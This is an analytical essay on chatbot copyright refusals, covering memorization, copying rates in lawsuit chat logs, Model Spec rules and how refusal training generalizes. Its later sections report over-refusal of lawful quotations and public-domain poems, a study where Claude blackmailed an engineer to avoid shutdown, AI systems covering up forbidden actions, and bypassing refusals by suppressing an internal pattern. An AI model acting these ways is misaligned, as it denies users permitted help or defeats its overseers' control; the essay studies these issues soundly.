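No one seems to have published a retest of the same books on later models. Retesting Gemini would be fairly cheap and would show whether Google has strengthened its filter. It would show less about the weights, since a model that output none of the text might have memorized just as much.

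### Stored text and text that users receive

Researchers have also recovered memorized text from models trained to refuse, including after further training. This is possible because refusal training mainly changes what the model outputs, not what its weights store.

The probability that a model recites a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which helps explain how a model can refuse reliably and still have the text memorized. Suppose a model assigns 99% to each of 50 tokens in a lyric, so that it recites the passage 61% of the time. Refusal training then makes the model begin with an apology almost every time, which cuts the probability of the first token to 0.1%. The chance of a recital falls to about 0.06%, but the other 49 probabilities haven't changed. Real refusal training may change more than this, but it can work very well without changing much.

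A refusal can also make a model appear to have memorized less text than it has. In Ahmed and colleagues' main test, GPT-4.1 produced only 4% of the Harry Potter book because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers point out that this result doesn't show whether the later chapters are in the model's weights.

Some memorized text would almost never appear in a model's output, even if the model never refused. In tests of Llama 3.1, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a 50-token passage from a book could have a probability of only about 10^-27 and still show signs of memorization, judging by the lower probabilities of comparable text the model hadn't seen. Nobody could make enough attempts to obtain such a passage. The researchers therefore propose calling text "extractable" only if the evidence shows memorization and a realistic number of attempts is almost certain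 to produce it.

By that definition, training a model to refuse can make text less extractable while leaving it just as memorized. This protects the developer against claims over outputs, but much less against claims over stored text, like the one in Munich.

The text that researchers can extract from a model also differs from the text that users receive. The researchers picked books they expected the models to know, supplied the opening words and asked hundreds of times for more, none of which someone does when asking for help with an email. Measuring how often copied text appears in ordinary use requires samples of real conversations.

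## How often copied text appears in ordinary use

The largest public counts of copied text in real conversations come from the New York lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both companies handed over millions of chat logs, and experts searched them for text from the articles and books in the cases. Most of the published results come from briefs in which the companies ask the court to rule for them without a trial, so the publishers' figures are public mainly through OpenAI's descriptions of them.

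### Articles and books in ChatGPT conversations

In the news cases, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). PayAuthors reports that OpenAI repeated the figure in its October brief.

The September brief doesn't define "verbatim" or give a minimum length for a match. The longest passages it mentions are 29 and 43 words. Most of the 24 would probably fall short of the 50 tokens, or about 37 words, that researchers usually require as evidence of memorization. Some short matches may also be quotations that many newspapers printed, such as a line from a speech.

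Few people are likely to ask about most of the publishers' 10.8 million works. Two-thirds of the Times's articles date from before 1981. The publishers' works include a set of sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the authors' case, a separate brief with the same title, covers 212 books by writers such as John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. In the same 20 million conversations, which contain 95 million answers, the expert found 14 instances of verbatim or nearly verbatim copying. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words long. HarperCollins's license would allow a passage of any of these lengths. OpenAI adds that none exceeded 0.017% of a book, but for 122 words to be that small a share, the book would have to be longer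 than *War and Peace*, so one of those figures is probably wrong.

| Who searched | Works | Conversations | Instances | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News publishers' articles | 20 million | 24 | 1.2 |
| Experts for the Times and Daily News | Their own articles | Not given | Not given | 1.1 |
| Expert for Ziff Davis | Its own articles | Not given | Not given | 0.2 |
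| Expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting | Its own articles | Not given | Not given | 0.08 |
| Expert for The Intercept | Its own articles | Not given | Not given | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 20 million | 14 | 0.7 |
| The authors' side | The authors' books | 108 million | 31 | 0.29 |

The experts didn't all search the same logs. At The Intercept's rate, 20 million conversations would contain less than half an instance, so its expert must have searched more than 20 million. The authors' total of 108 million conversations equals the 20 million sample plus the 78 million and 10 million chats that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over.

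ChatGPT copied from the 212 books 14 times and from the 10.8 million articles 24 times, a far higher rate per book than per article. Books are longer, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. The gap fits the research on memorization, since lines from a bestseller appear on many websites and lines from an old news story appear on few. People are also more likely to ask a chatbot about *A Game of Thrones* than about a 1970s city council meeting.

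### Copilot

Microsoft's figures cover its assistant, Copilot. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an expert found 24 responses matching the authors' books in 8.2 million conversations, or about 2.9 per million. (OpenAI's count for news articles is also 24, by coincidence.) All the matches came from ten of the 212 books. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this as "virtually no examples" of real-world output matching the authors' works.

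Those conversations were not a random sample. According to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*, Microsoft says the logs it gave the news publishers' expert, which also numbered 8.2 million, contained keywords suggesting use of the publishers' websites. That selection should make copied news easier to find than in Copilot's ordinary traffic. It helps less in finding copied novels, because someone asking about a Times article probably isn't asking for a chapter of a Grisham novel. The rate of 2.9 per million therefore doesn't show that Copilot copies books more often than ChatGPT does.

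### What a rate of 1.2 per million means

Twenty-four instances in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million, or about 1,200 per billion. If the sample were random, so small a count would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 770 to 1,800 per billion.

Judge Wang noted that OpenAI retains "tens of billions" of consumer chats, in an order described in eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. At the expert's rate, every ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 copied passages. Courts award statutory damages per work, so 12,000 copies of a few famous passages would cost OpenAI much less than one passage from each of 12,000 articles. Some passages may also be too short to infringe.

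The rate also depends on which works the experts look for, and a search for more works will usually find more copying. The New York cases cover the plaintiffs' articles and books but no music publisher's songs. These counts therefore leave out an important test of refusals, since lyrics are among the texts that chatbots most noticeably refuse to supply.

A verbatim count also misses close paraphrases and altered copies. One-word differences alone hid many matches in Mueller and colleagues' test. The count would miss even a summary that follows an article paragraph by paragraph.

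The 20 million conversations come only from the consumer version of ChatGPT, and the publishers say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs from its API. The newest models at issue in the authors' case are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the figures are weak evidence about the models people use now.

### The dispute over the chat logs

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, from December 2022 to November 2024. They accepted 20 million after OpenAI objected that each additional record would add to its costs. OpenAI then offered to search the sample for conversations involving the publishers instead of handing over all of it. Wang rejected the proposal, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

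In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, filed jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers allege that OpenAI:

- compressed tens of billions of consumer chats after the Times sued, which made them unsearchable
- destroyed billions of chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save, and kept deleting logs after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them
- replaced about 10% of the agreed sample, because it had deleted some of the chosen conversations and a processing error had affected others
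- claimed that it couldn't readily search its logs for their articles, although by June 2023 it had compiled 78 million chats and had tools for searching them.

OpenAI made 19 billion redactions to the sample before handing it over in December 2025. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers say it still hides some of their names and web addresses.

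The replaced conversations alone are unlikely to have changed the rate much. The rate in the original sample could be ten times as high only if the missing tenth had about 90 times as much copying per conversation as the rest. The wider deletions could matter more. Someone using ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely to delete the chat afterward, and how often that happened can't be measured from the surviving logs. The publishers also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages and so could have copied recent articles.

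OpenAI has given a different account of the logs. In filings that News Plaintiffs quote, it told the court the 78 million chats came from the same records as the sample, and that the sources the publishers wanted were incomplete and unrepresentative. In May 2026 it told the publishers they had been able to inspect this collection since April 2025. On its website, OpenAI calls the demand for 20 million conversations an invasion of its users' privacy and says it has complied with the order to hand them over.

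The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. Such a finding would be a penalty for OpenAI's conduct, so it wouldn't improve the estimate of the rate.

On September 4, 2026, the publishers asked for judgment on copied outputs from Microsoft but held back the same claims against OpenAI until the court rules on the sanctions motion, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

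### Why the rate might be low

Even if the rate of 1.2 per million is accurate, it doesn't show that refusals work. ChatGPT may be refusing most requests for protected text, it may have memorized little of the text that people request, or few people may request protected text. The table shows how each explanation could produce the same rate. Its figures are invented, and each row describes a billion conversations.

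| Main explanation | Requests for protected text | Refused or blocked | Answered without copying | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective refusals | 1,000,000 | 998,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Little memorization | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 988,800 | 1,200 |
| Few requests | 2,000 | 500 | 300 | 1,200 |

In the last row, the chatbot copies protected text for 60% of the people who ask for it, compared with about one in 800 in the first row, but the overall rate is the same in both.

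OpenAI's briefs contain some support for all three explanations. OpenAI writes that people don't use ChatGPT to get copies of old news articles, and that its models refuse such requests anyway. Both statements could be true, but if the first is, refusals have contributed little to the low rate of copied text.

The publishers' own estimate also suggests that few conversations involve their articles. In July 2025, they and their expert put the share of chats with relevant outputs at 0.001% to 0.006%, or 10 to 60 per million, according to a letter to the court from OpenAI (2025). If the estimate was right and all the verbatim copying occurred in those chats, ChatGPT copied text in roughly 2% to 12% of them. OpenAI's rate of 0.00012% is much lower because it is a share of all chats, including those about recipes, homework and computer code.

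For most of the articles, there is fairly good evidence that the models memorized little. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen works and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs, although refusals could have contributed to that result. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and special model settings, and by OpenAI's account still got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works they targeted. But 2.6% of several million articles is a large number, and those may be the articles people are most likely to request.

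OpenAI says it trained its models to recognize and decline requests for copyrighted text around the time ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and improved that training throughout 2023 and 2024. It calls the training "enormously successful" on its internal tests, but its briefs don't include a count of refusals in real conversations. It also uses an output filter containing the passages most prone to regurgitation in its tests. ChatGPT could therefore have memorized those passages well and still seldom show them to users.

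An expert could separate the explanations by taking a random sample of conversations and counting how many users asked for protected text, and how many of those requests ended in a refusal, a blocked answer, a copy or an answer in the model's own words. OpenAI's figures on filter hits would help count the blocked answers. A researcher could also give the same requests to a version of the model without refusal training or a filter, to see how much of the requested text it has memorized.

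Comparing logs from before and after a safeguard changed would also help. If OpenAI's filter for books and news articles had prevented much copying in ordinary use, the 78 million and 10 million chats, which predate it, should contain more copied text. But the authors' side found 0.29 instances per million in the combined logs, while OpenAI's expert found 0.7 per million in the 20 million sample. The filter may therefore have made little difference to copying from these books, but the two sides may also have counted differently. One expert would need to run the same search on both sets.

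If OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT to refuse, even the oldest logs can't show what happens without refusals, but logs could still show the effect of later improvements. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, copying fell sharply between GPT-4's June and November 2023 versions. If it fell as sharply in ordinary conversations, while users kept asking for books as often as before, that would be good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards reduced the number of copies people received.

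## What copyright refusals show about specifying safe behavior

Copyright refusals are easier to study than most other refusals because a statute defines infringement, courts publish their reasoning, and researchers can count copied words. For most other requests that developers write rules for, nobody can measure the harm a bad answer does. Problems with copyright refusals may also affect other safety rules, but this is an inference from cases such as song lyrics.

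### Fixed limits in place of fair use

Fair use depends on who is copying, for what purpose and with what effect on sales. A chatbot usually has only what the user has typed. Developers therefore rely on criteria a model or filter can check, such as word count or year of publication.

Suppose a critic reviewing a singer's career asks a chatbot for four lines of a 1985 song, to show how their meaning changes when the singer repeats them. The lines total 28 words and 150 characters. Anthropic's September 2026 rule forbids quoting any of them. The quotation is almost twice as long as Claude's leaked search instructions allowed, and those instructions also banned lyrics. It is far below the 200 words in HarperCollins's book license and just below the 160 characters that German law presumes lawful in an upload. OpenAI's rule permits a short excerpt but doesn't specify a length. None of the numerical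 limits depends on why the critic wants the lines.

A judge would begin with that reason. The fair use statute lists criticism among the purposes that can qualify, which helps the critic even if a magazine pays for the review. Lyrics are highly creative, which counts against the critic. Four lines out of 40 is a small share of the song, though quoting them is harder to defend if they are the chorus. The review won't replace the song or a lyrics website, so the harm to the market is probably slight, unless the publisher can show that critics normally pay for such quotations. The published review would very likely be fair use. Fair use is a little less certain for the chatbot's answer, because the developer supplies the lines but doesn't write the criticism.

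| Request | Anthropic's September 2026 rule | Case-by-case judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The critic asks for four lines of the 1985 song | Decline | Supply them |
| Someone asks for four lines, then the next four, until the song is complete | Decline every time | Supply the first four, then notice the pattern and stop |
| The critic asks for four lines of a song that has only eight | Decline | Unclear |
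| The critic asks for four lines of a song published in 1929 | Decline, although the song is in the public domain in the United States | Supply them |

Case-by-case judgment gives the better answer in the first and last rows, but only if the model judges well. It can't verify that the critic is a critic. If it accepts that claim from everyone, people who want free lyrics will soon learn to make it. The model may also answer the same request differently on different days.

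OpenAI defends explicit rules partly on these grounds. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer, and that specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts". It adds that a public rule helps people tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or what the company intended. If the model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would have to decide for itself what to refuse, and people outside the company would have no definite rule to dispute.

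Anthropic's rule on lyrics illustrates that last advantage. Its cutoff of 1929 is out of date, and anyone who reads the published prompt can see this and work out which songs it affects. If Claude had learned the same wrong date from training examples, researchers might have needed hundreds of test requests to discover it.

A fixed rule also makes audits easier. A tester can ask for 100 songs from each side of the cutoff and count the errors, and a second tester should get the same count. But the audit measures only whether the model follows the rule, so Claude could get a perfect score while refusing every critic who asked for four lines.

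OpenAI's rule on creators is too imprecise to get much of this benefit. OpenAI writes that its examples usually show a hard prompt near an important boundary, but the lyrics example in the Model Spec is a request for a whole song. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) complains that many of the examples are too easy to show where the line is. Mowshowitz agrees that reciting the full lyrics goes too far, but asks how much description of them is acceptable, and whether the model could have supplied the article in OpenAI's other example if there had been no paywall.

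A developer could combine the two approaches by letting the model always quote up to a set amount and use judgment beyond that. The German law on uploads works roughly like this. An allowance of 30 words would be enough for the critic. Someone could still collect a song in pieces, so the allowance would have to apply to the whole conversation, as HarperCollins's limit of 5% of a book does.

### Whether a rule's rank reflects harm or lawsuits

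In the February 2025 Model Spec, neither users nor outside developers could override the rule to respect creators. Mowshowitz lists the rules on sexual content involving minors, dangerous information and extremist violence in the same group. The instruction to support users' mental health was only a default, which users could change. OpenAI has since given the rule on creators its highest rank, Root.

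This order is strange if judged by harm alone. A leaked song costs its owners very little, whereas bad advice to someone in a mental health crisis could contribute to a death. One explanation is that music publishers and newspapers are organized, have lawyers and can claim statutory damages without proving a loss. People harmed by a chatbot in other ways often find it harder to show what happened or to prove that the chatbot caused it.

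This explanation is an inference that Mowshowitz doesn't propose, but OpenAI's own statements give it some support. The 2026 article says that the Model Spec's introduction, which includes the goal of avoiding legal harm, isn't a direct instruction to the model but should help resolve ambiguity in how to apply the rules. OpenAI's legal exposure can therefore properly influence how its model interprets a fairly unclear rule like "respect creators".

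The rule also reflects the law more than it reflects creators' losses. OpenAI's examples concern copied text, so the rule doesn't address Judge Chhabria's worry that creators could lose sales to machine-written books.

The best reply is that creators' losses are real harms, whatever OpenAI's motives. Songwriters and reporters earn part of their living from the right to control copies, and Congress gave them a strong legal remedy because copying is easy and each loss is hard to prove. A rule can protect a company from lawsuits because it protects people from injury. For example, a rule against child abuse material is no less justified because producing such material is also a crime.

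The other highly ranked rules are also evidence against the lawsuit explanation. In February 2025, the same group included a rule on targeted political manipulation, and a voter manipulated by a chatbot would struggle to sue anyone. Fear of lawsuits may help a rule rank highly, but OpenAI clearly has other reasons too.

A rule's rank determines who may override it, and isn't quite a measure of how serious the harm is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists the gravest harms separately as "red-line principles". These include weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse and mass surveillance, but not copyright. The mental health instruction may rank lower because different users want different kinds of support, not because OpenAI considers the harm minor.

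But by that reasoning the rule on creators should rank lower too, since a publisher searching its own catalog has good reason to override it. OpenAI writes that it imposes Root rules only when it believes they are necessary for the broad spectrum of developers and users. No developer or user needs a rule that stops a model from reciting songs to the company that owns them. OpenAI could have let licensed developers switch the rule off and made them responsible for any false claim to have a license. It may have doubted that it could check such claims, or that a court would let it shift liability to the developer.

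The rank also matters when two Root rules conflict, because the Model Spec then tells the model to default to inaction. For a request for text, this means withholding it.

### Blocking an output and removing an ability

Refusal training and output filters can stop a model from reciting a song that remains in its weights. Other refusals also leave the model with the knowledge it withholds. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment with 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. They then suppressed a single internal pattern associated with refusal, and accuracy rose to 93%.

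Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly found that they could strengthen or weaken copyright refusals in an open OpenAI model by adjusting one pattern. In both experiments, the safeguard seems to be a fairly small mechanism on top of an ability that training left intact. Someone who can alter the weights or finds the right prompt may be able to get around it.

Refusals differ in what the developer could do instead. A developer can leave a particular lyric out of the training data, and the model will still write good English. Instructions for making a particular poison are somewhat similar, although a capable model might work them out from ordinary chemistry. But the ability to write a threatening letter comes from the same general skill as the ability to write a complaint to a landlord, so no developer could remove it without ruining the model for ordinary work. For such requests, a refusal may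 be the only safeguard available inside the model.

When a chatbot refuses to transfer money or delete a customer's files, the danger comes from the tools it is connected to, not from anything the model has learned. The developer can disconnect the tool, and no prompt can reconnect it. The same can be true of requests for a private person's current address, when the model would have to search for it.

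| What the model declines to do | Where the ability comes from | Alternative to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Recite a protected song | Memorized text | Leave the text out of training, or filter exact matches |
| Explain how to make a poison | Specific facts and general chemistry | Leave some of the facts out, with uncertain results |
| Write a threatening letter | General writing skill | None that keeps the model useful |
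| Delete a customer's files | A connected tool | Disconnect the tool or require a person's approval |

If the harm happens only when a user receives the text, a refusal can prevent it without removing the text from the model. A song that stays in the weights doesn't reduce its publisher's sales. Stored lyrics can also help a model discuss the song accurately, and may help it detect when a lyric that a user presents as original copies the song. Without them, the model might present misquotations as accurate.

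This objection is strong for copyright in the United States, given the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. It is weaker in Germany, where the Munich court treated the stored lyrics themselves as an infringement, and weaker still for dangerous information. Leaking some lyrics does little damage, and a court can order the developer to pay for it. Nobody can undo the release of a workable recipe for a weapon, so a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts might be good enough for songs but unacceptable for weapons.

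Researchers are also looking for an option between blocking an output and leaving the knowledge out of the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarizes a method that confines dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and dangerous applications, to separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. If the method worked for memorized books, a publisher could have its own catalog switched on while everyone else used the model without it. That would solve the problem of licensed users better than OpenAI's Root rule does. But the books would still be stored in the switched-off module, so the method might not protect the developer in a German court.

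### How far refusal training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every request it will receive, so the value of refusal training depends on how the model behaves in cases the training examples didn't cover.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

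In another set of examples, much less like the test, a user had the ethical problem and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behavior. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs helped too. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than only showing it what to do. They also warn that training on test-like cases can hide a problem, because it improves the test score much more than it improves behavior elsewhere.

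Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's examples of unwanted behavior include AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that generalize better than direct training, mostly in experiments on older models, and didn't claim to have solved the problem. But Lindsey's post is a reason not to assume that those methods work for every kind of behavior.

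Neither is about copyright refusals. Kutasov and colleagues' article mentions copyright only as a sample topic for the advice conversations, a dispute over AI-generated content. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that their findings apply to lyrics.

Some results from copyright tests look like the effects of narrow training. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o refused direct requests for protected books but not prompts that supplied the opening words, and GPT-3.5 refused requests for lyrics far more often than requests for books. One would expect roughly this pattern if OpenAI trained both models to refuse using mainly examples of direct requests, and if GPT-3.5's examples were mainly requests for songs. But OpenAI hasn't published the training examples, and GPT-4o usually copied so little when continuing the books that it had no reason to refuse.

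Training can also generalize too broadly. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of refusals to recite recent songs. Those examples fit a rule to respect songwriters, to protect the developer from lawsuits, or to never recite verse. A model that learned never to recite verse would refuse to recite Keats, whose poems are out of copyright. Claude 3 Haiku refused most of the old poems that Liu and colleagues requested.

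In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how a developer might influence which rule a model learns from examples by first training it on documents that explain them. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

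Li and colleagues also compared three sets of written rules for an AI's behavior. The first contained only five rules, the second added reasons for them, and the third instead added detailed subrules about as long in total as the reasons. Both additions improved behavior in unfamiliar situations. Reasons were better at preventing a model from twisting its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. One model did this 20% of the time with the five rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. These results support explaining the purpose of a copyright rule to the model, but they are also evidence that more detailed rules help.

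Economic theory suggests another reason why models might refuse too much. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model someone who can train an agent in only some situations and hopes that its preferences will also shift in the rest. In their model, the best training usually overcorrects by pushing the agent further in the trained situations than the trainer wants.

Suppose a developer wants a model to quote at most two lines of any work, but the model tends to quote ten. The developer trains it on examples about songs, and its behavior with other works moves only halfway toward those examples. If the examples quote two lines, the model will quote six lines of a novel. If they quote none, it will quote five. The stricter examples bring novels closer to the target, but a critic who asks for four lines of a song now gets nothing.

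These numbers are invented, and Gao and Wolitzky don't discuss copyright. Their argument suggests that developers may knowingly accept some over-refusal in exchange for better behavior in cases they can't train on. But the result depends on the trainer knowing something about how the agent's preferences can change. If any pattern of change is possible, the benefit disappears, and the trainer should concentrate on the most important cases.

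The best objection to worrying about narrow training comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a model's weakness to one particular jailbreak. Requests for famous lyrics are also fairly narrow, since people phrase them in similar ways and a filter can catch many of the failures. The objection is less convincing for copyright as a whole. Claude once produced "Sweet Home Alabama" when the user had asked for a new poem, and training on lyric requests would not have prepared it for that.

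Researchers could test this with Li and colleagues' method. They would give one of two copies of a model documents about the public domain, quotation and permission, then train both copies on the same refusals of recent songs. Next, they would ask both for old poems, modern novels, new translations of old books and edits to a user's own song. If the copy given the documents refused more of the requests for protected text and fewer of the others, learning the reasons for copyright refusals would have reduced both kinds of error.

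### Whether a model should admit to legal caution

When the critic asks for four lines, a chatbot can decline in several ways. It can say that supplying them would violate copyright, which is probably false. It can say that it wants to respect the songwriter, which suggests that the critic doesn't. Or it can say that its developer has it withhold lyrics as a precaution, and that quoting a few lines in a review may well be lawful.

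The last answer is the most useful to the critic, who can then look up the lyrics elsewhere and quote them without worry. A false legal explanation, such as GPT-4's claims that some public-domain books were under copyright, can do lasting damage because people may repeat it. A teacher who believed such a claim might stop using a poem that anyone may copy.

OpenAI writes in the Model Spec that users of its consumer products should have "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". It provides this transparency mainly through the document itself, so the commitment doesn't mean ChatGPT will explain each refusal. But even a careful reader has to guess how the rule on creators relates to the goal of avoiding legal harm.

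Developers have a legal reason to say less, because if an answer mentions legal caution, copyright owners could quote it in a complaint, as the music publishers did with Claude's early refusals. That risk has been smaller since *Cox v. Sony*, but it remains. The concern behind Anthropic's leaked instruction not to admit infringement would be a reason for Claude to say plainly that it doesn't supply lyrics, without giving an opinion on whether the user could lawfully copy them.

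Explaining a refusal can also help people get around it. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about a different rule, which lets the model refuse a request because the user seems to have bad intentions. Users learn from such a refusal to sound less suspicious and try again. A user who learns that a song's date is the problem may likewise claim that the song is older. Anthropic's rule already has Claude ignore what the user says about the date, so the company could explain the rule without weakening it much.

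It is harder to be sure that the model's explanation for a refusal is true. A developer may want both to avoid lawsuits and to treat songwriters fairly, in which case citing "legal caution rather than ethics" would be as misleading as citing ethics alone. The model may also be unable to identify the reason, as GPT-4.1's doubtful explanations for refusing Wikipedia pages suggest. Lindsey expects a model's written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to its thinking as more of that thinking happens internally. A model can truthfully report a rule in its instructions, but it has no special access to the company lawyers' concerns, so the developer would have to publish its reasons before the model could report them reliably.

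Candor may matter during training as well as in conversation. If stated reasons affect what a model learns, as Li and colleagues found, a misleading reason could affect behavior unrelated to copyright. A model that learned to treat its developer's legal exposure as a moral principle might become reluctant to help a user with a justified complaint against that developer. If it learned only to avoid lawsuits, it might be willing to harm people who can't sue. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

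Copyright scholars seem to have written little about how a model should explain these refusals, and most alignment research on models' stated reasons concerns more serious behavior. But a developer could make sure that a refusal doesn't look like an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers and the MemFree filter's invented Harry Potter passage both looked like real answers. The critic who gets four invented lines may print them, but would at least know to look elsewhere after an unexplained refusal.
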